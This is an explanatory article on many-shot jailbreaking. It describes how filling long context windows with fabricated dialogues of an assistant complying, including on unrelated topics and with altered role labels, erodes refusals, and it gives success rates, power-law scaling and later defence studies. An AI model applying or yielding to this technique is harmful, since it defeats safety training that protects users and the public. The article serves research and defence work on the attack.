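# Long context windows and the jailbreaks they make possible

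## Context windows, in-context learning and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. At the start of 2023, a typical commercial model's window held about as much as a long essay. As of late 2026, the leading models accept several novels at once. The extra room is useful for reading contracts or whole codebases, but it also gives whoever writes the input far more space to push a model towards answers its developer trained it to withhold.

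Models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens, according to *Understand and count tokens*, Google's documentation page for developers using its Gemini models. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it uses. For Gemini, 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words. Gemini also converts images and sound into tokens, with 258 for a small image and 32 for each second of audio.

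A context window contains the user's question, which is often the smallest item, along with the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents, search results, and the answer as the model generates it. Several parties can therefore write into the same input, and some of them may be hostile even when the user is not. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which announced a way for developers to connect its models to outside tools, acknowledged that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct a model to take unintended actions.

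A language model that has only been trained on huge quantities of text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency later through safety training, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it refuses harmful requests. Developers can leave this step out. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used a "helpful-only" model, tuned to follow instructions but not trained to be harmless, and this model answered the requests that an ordinary assistant declines. Safety training makes refusal the probable response to a harmful request, but it does not reliably remove the knowledge behind the answer. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what safety training taught it to refuse.

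Some jailbreaks exploit in-context learning, an ability that developers want. In-context learning means picking up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a prompt contains five film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and ends with a sixth that has no label. The model will usually supply the label, even though the prompt doesn't state the task. Each labelled review is called a shot, or demonstration.

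In-context learning can do more with a longer context window. Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, describes giving a Gemini model a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a dictionary and about 400 sentences paired with their translations. Using only these materials, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them. The sentence pairs are shots in the strict sense, but the grammar and dictionary are closer to a textbook, so the result cannot be credited to demonstrations alone. The guide also recommends prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples and reports that they can perform similarly to models fine-tuned for the task. Safety training is itself largely fine-tuning, so if examples in a prompt can rival fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, they might also counteract a model's training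 on when to refuse.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

In the first half of 2023, the standard version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT, had a context window of about 4,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4* documentation gives a window of 8,192 tokens for GPT-4, which the company announced that March, and Microsoft's *gpt-4-32k* catalogue entry lists 32,768 for a longer variant. In June, OpenAI was still admitting people to GPT-4 from a waitlist. Anthropic made the largest increase of that spring on 11 May, when it raised the limit of its Claude models from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or around 75,000 words (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). OpenAI overtook it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had a window of 128,000 tokens according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* documentation, and in November Anthropic raised its own limit to 200,000. The programmer Simon Willison covered these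 increases on his blog, in *Introducing Claude 2.1*.

Over 2023, the context windows available to customers grew fiftyfold, from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Anil and colleagues report much larger growth "over the course of 2023", from 4,000 to 10 million tokens, but for the upper number they cite the technical report on Gemini 1.5, a model that Google announced in February 2024. Customers never had access to a 10-million-token window. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), a post on Google's blog, gives three numbers for Gemini 1.5 Pro: 128,000 tokens as standard, up to 1 million for a limited group in a private preview, and 10 million in internal research. Nikolay Savinov, one of the project's research leads, told Gartenberg that 10 million was already close to the thermal limit of Google's chips.

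Publicly available context windows kept growing for a while. By August 2024, an earlier version of Google's *Long context* guide listed 2 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta later advertised 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, according to the news article *Anthropic's Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts*. The article's figures may be unreliable, since it also gives 2 million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google lists an input limit of 1,048,576.

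Since then, most leading developers have settled on context windows of around 1 million tokens, which is less than Google offered two years earlier. The late-2026 figures in the table come from Google's token guide, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Anthropic's *Models overview* and xAI's *grok-4.6* page.

| Developer | Model | Context window in tokens | How input and output share it |
|---|---|---|---|
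| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | One budget for input, reasoning and answer |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | At most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | At most 128,000 for output |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 500,000 | No split listed |

These limits apply to the API, the interface through which other programs call a model. Consumer apps can allow much less. AI Toolbox (2026), a vendor of browser extensions, reports that the Gemini app allows 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and 1 million only on the higher ones. An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of tokens may therefore be possible for a developer with an API account but not for someone using a free app.

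Price does little to deter long-context jailbreaks. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, so the longest allowed input costs about $18.

### Advertised and usable length

A model's documented context window is the most text the interface will accept. It doesn't measure how well the model uses that text, and the usual demonstrations of long context are easy. When Anthropic introduced its 100,000-token window, its staff loaded all of *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens), changed one line so that Mr. Carraway worked as a software engineer, and asked the model what was different. It found the change in 22 seconds. Researchers call this kind of test, with one odd item and one question about it, a needle in a haystack.

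Google reports accuracy of up to about 99% when a model has to find a single item in a long prompt, but cautions that accuracy is lower with several items and varies widely with the context. It advises developers who need 100 facts at 99% accuracy to send about 100 separate requests. It also recommends leaving out tokens the task does not need and placing the question at the end of long prompts. This advice implies that models do not use every part of their window equally well.

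Anthropic draws the same distinction. *Anthropic's Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts* reports that when the company extended Claude Sonnet 4's window, a representative spoke of enlarging the "effective context window", the portion that the model can understand, but declined to explain the techniques. Without a published method, outsiders cannot tell how large that portion is.

A model's advertised context length limits how much text an attacker can send, but it does not measure how strongly the 600,000th token affects the answer. A weakness that researchers find at 50,000 tokens may grow, level off or fade at 500,000. Poor recall does not guarantee safety either, because a model that cannot list the 100 facts in a document may still pick up the document's general pattern, which may be enough for an attack to work.

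### Counting the possible inputs

Longer windows multiply the number of different inputs a model can receive. If a vocabulary has 100,000 (10^5) tokens and each position can hold any of them, there are 10^(5n) possible inputs of exactly n tokens. That makes 10^20,000 possible inputs of 4,000 tokens and 10^5,000,000 of a million tokens. For comparison, there are 10^80 possible inputs of 16 tokens, which equals a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

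A model with a million-token window has too many possible inputs to test, but this does not show that it is less safe than a model with a shorter window. Testing every input was already impossible when windows allowed only 10^20,000 of them, and almost all of the possible sequences are gibberish. The number of inputs also depends only on the vocabulary and the length, so it is the same for a model that refuses every harmful request and one that refuses none. For example, a model that accepts a million tokens but bases its answer only on the last hundred has 10^5,000,000 possible inputs, yet an attacker gains no advantage by making a prompt longer than a hundred tokens.

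To jailbreak a model, an attacker must find an input that steers it towards a harmful answer, which can be hard. One family of attacks searches for such inputs by computing how small changes to the prompt alter the model's output. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems. Long contexts become a practical concern if a simple method can produce these inputs without any search, and if it works better as the prompt gets longer.

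### Two routes, two measures

Long inputs could weaken safety training in two ways. First, an attacker can fill the context window with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, a method known as many-shot jailbreaking. The size of the window limits how many examples fit. Anil and colleagues could show Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fewer examples than the other models they tested because its window ended at 4,096 tokens. Second, padding, which is added text that demonstrates no harmful behaviour, might make refusals less reliable because the harmful request becomes a small part of a very long input.

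Every added demonstration also lengthens the prompt, so researchers can easily confuse the effect of more demonstrations with the effect of a longer prompt. To separate the two effects, they need a comparison prompt of the same length with harmless filler in place of the demonstrations.

A common measure in this research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. If it answers 30 requests out of 200, the rate is 15%. Because there can be thousands of replies to check, a second program usually decides which ones count as refusals, so the result depends on how that program classifies them as well as on the choice of requests. The rate also doesn't distinguish well between models that rarely comply. On 200 requests, a model that would comply once in a thousand attempts and one that would comply once in a million will both most likely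 score zero.

Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, picks up such differences. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one particular response, so a lower value means a more likely response. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an NLL of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6 and one in a million 13.8. In the form that Anil and colleagues use, with slightly simpler notation:

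NLL = E[ −log P(a | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q) ]

The pairs q₁, a₁ to qₙ, aₙ are the n demonstrations, each a question with its answer. The request under test, q, follows them, and a is the harmful answer whose probability the researchers measure. E is the average over many test requests and many selections of demonstrations. This measurement can detect an attack getting stronger while the model still refuses every time, so researchers can fit a trend to results from short prompts and forecast the effect of longer ones.

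Negative log-likelihood (NLL) also has drawbacks. Researchers need the model's probabilities to compute it, and developers do not always disclose them; Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for this reason. The value also grows with the length of the answer, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has an NLL of about 69, which corresponds to a chance of roughly one in 10^30 for that exact wording. The model may still be quite likely to comply in other words. An NLL figure is therefore most informative when compared with others from the same test set, and researchers need an attack success rate to show how often the model complies.

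## How jailbreak success rises with the number of demonstrations

Researchers used demonstrations to weaken refusals before models had long context windows. Anil and colleagues credit Rao and colleagues with proposing the method in 2023 and Wei and colleagues with studying it the same year, both with a few demonstrations in a short prompt. According to Anil and colleagues, standard safety training stops this short version. They wanted to know whether that training still works when the prompt contains hundreds of demonstrations, which the longer windows of 2023 had only just made possible.

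Anthropic announced the results on 2 April 2024, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, published the full paper later that year. Later studies of many-shot jailbreaking build on this paper.

### How the experiments worked

Each test prompt presents its demonstrations as an earlier conversation with the assistant, although the target model wrote none of the answers. For the harmful requests and the insults, the helpful-only model described above wrote the answers. Most experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023.

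Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of behaviour. For harmful requests, they had the helpful-only model write about 10,000 questions that break developers' usage policies, roughly 2,500 in each of four categories, and reviewed 200 per category by hand. The results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods, though the appendix describing the dataset lists abusive or fraudulent content instead of discrimination. For personality, they used yes/no questions from a public dataset that test whether a model claims traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. For insults, they used 568 harmless human-written questions, on subjects such as cooking and buying a guitar, and counted how often the model replied rudely.

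Only the harmful requests are directly relevant to misuse. An insult, or a "yes" to a question about psychopathy, shows that the demonstrations have changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give anyone dangerous information.

To count successes on the harmful requests, the team gave Claude 2.0 about 12 labelled examples and had it sort replies into refusals and potentially harmful answers. Claude 2.0 was therefore judging its own output, but this probably did not distort the results much, because its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. The classifier did not test whether harmful advice would work, so some of the answers it counted as successes may have been vague or wrong.

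The team also kept the final questions the same at every prompt length and varied only the number of demonstrations before them, so any difference between the results at 64 and 128 shots cannot come from easier questions.

### The rates for Claude 2.0

The table shows the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered, as Anil and colleagues report it.

| Shots | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated | Violent or hateful |
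|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.78% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 1.95% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 8.20% | 11.72% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 33.20% | 31.25% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 64.45% | 39.84% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 67.58% | 57.42% | 39.06% |

The attack has almost no effect with up to eight shots, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that Claude 2.0 resists it. The attack's success rate for deception then rises from about 6% at 16 shots to 37% at 64, and at 205 shots the model complies with most requests in every category except violent or hateful content. The lack of early change is partly due to the choice of measure, since the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer was already falling over the first few shots, following the power law explained in the next section.

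Every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/256, so each is probably based on 256 replies. If so, 0.39% is a single reply, and the sampling error for rates near 50% is about six percentage points either way. The overall rise is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. Anil and colleagues say they saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates for deception, violence and regulated goods were clearly still climbing at that length. The discrimination rate rose by only eight replies between 128 and 205 shots, so it may have been levelling off.

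Other behaviours took far fewer shots to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, it gave the undesirable answer nearly every time with more than 128 shots. The number of shots needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour.

### Models from other developers

Anil and colleagues tested whether the weakness was specific to Anthropic's training by running the psychopathy questions on five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. About 128 shots were enough to make all five give psychopathic answers close to 100% of the time.

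The results on yes-or-no questions show that models from four developers can pick up an undesirable pattern from a long prompt. They are weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because a model that answered at random would match the trait about half the time, and safety training probably focuses less on these questions than on requests for weapons. The paper's detailed success rates for harmful requests come only from Claude 2.0.

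Before making the attack public, Anil and colleagues met with other large developers to explain it and what they knew about defences. In the announcement, they argued that publishing would speed up work on a fix, and that others would soon discover such a simple attack anyway. They also thought it was a good time to deal with the problem because the models of 2024 were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic had already added some defences to its own systems.

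### How many demonstrations fit in a window

The longest prompts in the harmful-request tests held 205 demonstrations in nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens per demonstration. At that size, a window of 4,096 tokens fits about 12 demonstrations, a window of 128,000 tokens fits about 375, and a window of a million tokens fits about 2,900.

A 4,096-token window holds few demonstrations, which helps explain why the attack received little attention before 2023. At 8 to 16 shots, Claude 2.0 answered between 1% and 6% of the requests about deception and under 2% in the other categories. With a 4,096-token window, the same model would have seemed almost immune without any improvement in its training.

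A million tokens can hold 2,900 examples, but this figure measures capacity and does not predict success. It is 14 times the most that Anil and colleagues tried on these requests, and a model may not use 2,900 examples as effectively as it uses 200. They also tested a model that Anthropic has since replaced many times, and developers have changed their safety training in that time.

The number of demonstrations that fit in a context window also depends on their length. A detailed answer to a harmful question takes hundreds of tokens, while a yes/no question with its answer can take a few dozen. A 4,096-token window has room for 128 demonstrations if they average 32 tokens each. Short windows therefore offer more protection against requests for long, detailed instructions than against attempts to change a model's stated attitudes with yes/no examples.

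### Demonstrations on other topics

Many-shot jailbreaking is more worrying because the demonstrations don't have to match the final request. If they did, an attacker would need a large collection of answers on the forbidden subject, and anyone who already had those would have less need for the model.

Anil and colleagues tested whether the demonstrations have to match the topic of the harmful request. For requests about deception, the attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations about deception. The team then repeated the test for each of the four categories. Leaving out the target category usually lowered the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of demonstrations.

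A plausible explanation is that the model infers the simplest rule that fits the examples. If every example concerns discrimination, the rule may be that this assistant answers questions about discrimination, which doesn't apply to fraud or fake reviews. If the examples cover many subjects, the best fit is that this assistant answers everything. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it does show that what the model learns from varied examples extends beyond the subjects they cover.

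"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also suggests that a long and varied enough prompt could be a "universal" jailbreak that works for any request. The evidence for this is thin, because the tests covered four categories on one model, and the helpful-only model had written all the questions in a similar style.

### Changes in formatting

The standard prompt contains hundreds of role tags, the labels that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A developer could detect and block this repetition, so Anil and colleagues used the insult questions to test three versions of the prompt with altered labels.

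"Many-shot Jailbreaking" plots the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer against the number of shots on logarithmic axes, and the results lie close to a straight line. Changing the labels on the dialogue turns moved the line up or down but left its slope about the same, so each additional shot helped the attack about as much as before. The altered prompts even seemed to work slightly better than the standard one. The paper suggests this may be because safety training used the normal labels, so the new ones fell outside what the model had learned to refuse.

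They also looked at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to calculate the average difference between its activations at the user's label and at the assistant's. In 100 other conversations, they replaced both labels with unrelated words, such as names of fruit. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the new words came to resemble those at the correct original labels. The model had inferred from context who was speaking, so a filter that looks only for the standard labels would miss prompts that the model can still interpret.

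The comparison of slopes is narrower evidence than the topic tests. It used insults, which Claude 2.0 produced after very few shots, and the paper does not include the same comparison for harmful requests.

### The HarmBench run

A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare jailbreaks. It sent 200 requests in six areas, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, to Claude 2.0 through Anthropic's public API. With 128 shots, the model complied with 31% of them. Of the earlier black-box methods in the benchmark, which need no access to a model's internals, PAIR did best on Claude 2.0, with a success rate of 2%. PAIR uses a second language model to write the attacks.

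The comparison is complicated by the use of different classifiers to judge the two attacks. HarmBench has its own, while Anil and colleagues used GPT-4. On 200,000 sample replies from the benchmark, the two agreed 91% of the time. Where they disagreed, the reply was harmful according to HarmBench's labels in 77% of cases and according to GPT-4 in 23%. GPT-4 therefore counted fewer replies as successes, which probably made the many-shot result lower than it would have been with HarmBench's classifier.

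The 31% is also lower than most of the rates from the main experiment, where Claude 2.0 answered between 29% and 64% of the team's own requests at 128 shots, depending on the category. The attack did worst in the areas where HarmBench has few distinct requests, which therefore supplied few of the demonstrations. The paper cautions against taking the low rates there as evidence that the model resists such requests.

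Anil and colleagues also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks can raise the success rate at a given prompt length, though the benefit varies.

### Weak points in the original evidence

The basic attack needs API access, because the attacker has to supply both sides of an invented conversation. When the paper came out, consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not allow this. The measured success rates therefore apply to anyone with an API account, and are weak evidence of what a person typing into a chat window could achieve.

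Outsiders cannot rerun the main experiments because the code, the data and most of the models are private. The paper describes the HarmBench run as both an independent replication and an unofficial attempt at one. The run rules out a simple bug in the original code, but members of the same team carried it out on the same model.

The paper has no error bars, arguing that limited computing resources are better used to show the same trend on several datasets than to measure one of them precisely. That is reasonable for a rate that climbs from zero to 70%, but comparisons between categories or neighbouring shot counts are unreliable without error bars.

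### Results on newer models

Other groups have since tested the attack. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues ran many-shot prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that context length matters more than the content of the demonstrations, which a later section examines. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends the work to multimodal models, which accept images and other inputs as well as text. The success rate rose with the number of harmful demonstrations for every model and type of attack in that study. It also rose with the share of demonstrations that were harmful, so harmless examples in the same prompt partly counteracted the harmful ones.

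Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful figures for newer text models in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. The paper is mainly about a defence, but they also measured how often the attack succeeds without one. They judged the replies using Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Success rate without a defence | Shots |
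|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 32 or 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 32 or 256 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | 256 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 256 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 32 |

Some of the shot counts are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its main table, labelled 32 shots, gives 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. But in the passage on longer prompts, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen climbs from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the same main table, so they may be mislabelled too.

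Chen and colleagues, a separate team, also found that more demonstrations generally produce more harmful answers, but their results show a limit that the original experiments did not reach. The attack's success rate on Llama peaked at 64 shots and was no higher at 256. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 complied more often as the prompts grew, but still refused almost nine in ten requests at 256 shots. In the original experiments, Claude 2.0 answered between 39% and 73% of requests at 205 shots.

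The evidence that the leading developers had largely fixed the problem by 2025 is mixed. If the 32-shot label is right, GPT-4o's 10.2% falls within Claude 2.0's range of 4% to 18% at the same number of shots. The prompts were also short. Chen and colleagues list an average input of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, about 2% of its context window. The low rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots are better evidence of progress, although those shots may have been much shorter than the 340-token shots in Anthropic's tests.

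Resistance to many-shot prompts did not carry over to other attacks either. In the same experiments, an attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded against GPT-4o on 89.3% of HarmBench requests.

Comparing success rates between studies is risky because they depend so much on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in three ways. For attacks in languages that are rare in training data, the average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the replies for keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies against a stricter standard. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Because these choices can change results so much, the gap between 73% for Claude 2.0 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is hard to interpret. The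 finding that success rises with the number of demonstrations is more reliable, because each team kept its judge and test set fixed while it added demonstrations.

There is little published evidence on more recent models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful demonstrations in a plain question-and-answer format never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the test used a few shots rather than hundreds. Claude 2.0 also refused nearly every harmful request at eight shots, so this result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to a full context window.

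## The power law and how to read it

As an attacker adds demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers falls along a regular curve. Anil and colleagues describe it with this formula:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and NLL(n) is the average NLL of the harmful answer after n of them. C, α and K are constants that researchers estimate by fitting the curve to their measurements.

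C is the part of the NLL that demonstrations can remove, measured at one shot. A model with a higher C starts out more resistant. The exponent α determines how fast demonstrations remove that part. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the removable part by 2^(−α), so going from 500 shots to 1,000 shrinks it by the same proportion as going from one to two. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds shots.

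Researchers usually plot this relationship with logarithmic scales on both axes. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line with a slope of −α. If K is positive, the curve flattens as NLL approaches K. Subtracting K from every measurement would make it straight, but that requires knowing K.

Anil and colleagues call the intercept of this line the "zero-shot" likelihood of a successful attack. Strictly, it is the value at one shot, C + K. A logarithmic axis has no zero, and the formula gives an infinite NLL at n = 0. The name may come from how the team counted shots. Its code scores every answer in a prompt, including the first, which has no demonstrations before it. If the team plotted that answer at n = 1, the intercept is a zero-shot measurement.

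### A worked example

If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, NLL is 8 divided by the square root of the number of shots. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The last column converts NLL back into a probability.

| Shots | NLL | exp(−NLL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

An attacker who wants an NLL of 1 needs 64 shots. The attacker needs 256 if the developer doubles C to 16, or 4,096 if the developer instead halves α to 0.25. At the 340 tokens per demonstration in the Claude 2.0 tests, 256 shots take about 87,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window, but 4,096 shots would take about 1.4 million, more than the leading models accept.

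Raising K, by contrast, caps the probability however long the context window is. With K = 2, NLL never falls below 2, so the probability stays under about 14%.

Reaching an NLL of L takes (C / (L − K))^(1/α) shots, so doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. A higher C can adequately protect a model with a limited context window, especially if α is small. But it only delays the attack, and another jailbreak that lowers C would cancel the gain.

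### Detecting change before an attack succeeds

In the worked example, NLL falls from 8 to 4 between one shot and four, while the probability rises from 0.03% to 1.8%. The change in NLL is obvious, but a tester who collected 100 replies at each length would expect no successes at one shot and about two at four shots, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is more sensitive because researchers can give the model a prewritten harmful answer and measure the probability it assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to produce such an answer itself.

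The method also takes little compute. A language model processes text from left to right, so its probabilities for the tenth answer in a prompt depend only on the text before it. One pass over a prompt with 256 demonstrations therefore yields 256 measurements, each with a different number of demonstrations before it. But measurements at neighbouring lengths share most of their questions and answers. Anil and colleagues accepted some bias in exchange for less random variation. Their curves would probably look rougher if they had used fresh questions for every point.

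### Why NLL is not a success rate

Because NLL scores only one wording of an answer, it can stay very high even when a model often complies. For Claude 2.0 on the four categories of harmful requests, the plotted NLL is roughly 400 to 560 from 1 shot to 64. Even an NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about one in 10^174. Yet at 64 shots the model complied with 14% to 37% of the requests, depending on the category. Similarly, NLL in the insult tests was above 100 at prompt lengths where most replies were rude.

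The gap nearly disappears on yes-or-no questions, where the answer is so short that exp(−NLL) is close to the probability that the model gives it. An NLL of 0.001 on the psychopathy questions means the model gives the undesirable answer about 99.9% of the time.

Another discrepancy comes from averaging the NLL over many requests, because exp(−mean NLL) is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and can be much lower. If a model has a 90% chance of giving the scored answer to one request and a 0.01% chance for another, the ordinary mean is about 45%, but the geometric mean is just under 1%. A few requests that the model firmly refuses can therefore make an attack look weak even when it works well on the rest.

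For both reasons, the percentages in the worked example are not forecasts of how often a real model would comply.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary in-context learning, so they measured NLL on six tasks unrelated to safety:

- LogiQA: logic questions about short passages
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions
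- Winogrande: working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to
- TriviaQA: general knowledge
- CommonsenseQA: everyday common sense
- CREAK: judging whether claims about people and things are true

On all six, the NLL of the correct answer also fell roughly as a power law as they added examples.

Anil and colleagues ran the six harmless tasks on a different model from the attacks. According to the paper's appendix, it was the base model for Claude 2.0, although they name Claude 2.0 itself in the caption to these plots in Anthropic's announcement. A base model has had no fine-tuning, so power-law learning from examples does not depend on safety training or a flaw in it.

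Many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning follow similar curves, which makes it more plausible that the jailbreak is in-context learning applied to harmful examples. The four categories of harmful requests also had similar exponents, which fits a single general process.

A shared power-law curve does not prove that the model uses the same internal circuits for both tasks, because different processes can produce power laws. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained to predict the next token must adapt to its context, whatever its architecture, and they reproduced power-law curves on synthetic data. If they are right, two tasks could produce the same curve through entirely different circuits.

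A power law can appear even when no learning takes place. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) models an attacker who repeatedly samples answers to the same prompt without adding demonstrations. Each prompt has a fixed chance of producing an unsafe answer, but that chance is much lower for some prompts than for others. Averaging over prompts can produce a power law in the number of attempts, although no individual prompt follows one.

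Stronger evidence for a shared mechanism would come from disabling the circuits behind one kind of learning and checking whether the other stops too. If the circuits are the same, a defence that blocks the attack inside the model could also damage the model's ability to learn from useful examples.

### Alternatives to the simple power law

The simple formula fits poorly at low shot counts. On the psychopathy questions, the models' curves became straight on a log-log plot only after enough shots. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a bounded power law that allows for a slower start:

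NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, n_c, is roughly the number of shots at which NLL starts to fall noticeably. Well above n_c, the formula behaves like the simple power law. The formula also gives a finite value, C + K, at n = 0, so it has a zero-shot intercept.

The bounded version closely fitted the psychopathy results for a family of models older than Claude 2.0, even with few examples. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit well only because it has an extra constant. Adding constants can improve a formula's fit to existing measurements while making its predictions of new ones less accurate.

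Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by comparing both power laws with an S-shaped logistic curve and a formula derived from Bayes' theorem. They trained small models on synthetic text and fitted each formula to all of the results, then refitted it to only the first 5% of the points to predict the rest. They also fitted all four formulas to results from seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning, personality and jailbreaking tests. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average measured probability.

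| Formula | Small models, all points | Small models, predicted from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic curve | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian formula | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |

All four formulas describe the small models' full results almost equally well, but the bounded power law makes the worst predictions, with nearly twice the error of the simple power law. On the real models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The power law therefore summarizes the data reasonably well, but the data are not enough to identify it as the correct formula.

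Arora and colleagues scored the four formulas on probabilities, whereas Anil and colleagues fitted negative log-likelihood, so the comparison doesn't directly test the original fits. Arora and colleagues also found that all four formulas fitted the small models less well after fine-tuning. This matters because the models attackers target have all had safety training.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* proposes another S-shaped curve, this time for the probability of success. In its simplest form, every harmful demonstration multiplies the odds that the model is in a harmful "mode" by the same factor. The probability of success hardly changes at first, then climbs quickly and levels off. If it levels off near 100%, the remaining chance of refusal shrinks exponentially, eventually faster than any power law. The two approaches could agree over the prompt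 lengths tested so far and still give different forecasts for much longer prompts.

### When more examples make results worse

Extra demonstrations sometimes hurt performance on harmless tasks, although every formula of this kind with a positive exponent predicts that they always help. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave exactly the right answer with up to 1,024 examples. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54% with 8 examples and 78% with 256, then dropped to 67% with 1,024. openPangu, a model with 1 billion parameters, scored 69% on easy science questions with no examples and 18% with 128.

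Accuracy sometimes rose with more examples. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 48% with 8 examples to 55% with 1,024. The best number of examples depended on both the model and the task.

Ou and colleagues built AdapShot, which chooses how many examples to use for each question. It ranks the available examples by relevance and adds them in steps, checking after each step whether the model is confident enough to answer. On CoLA, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 86.41% with about 60 examples chosen this way and 67.91% with a fixed set of 256.

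They take this result as evidence that larger models are highly sensitive to irrelevant examples. But AdapShot changes which examples the model receives as well as how many, so the comparison doesn't show that 60 examples are better than 256 of the same quality. The drop on QNLI is clearer evidence that adding examples can hurt performance, because both scores come from the ordinary fixed-number method.

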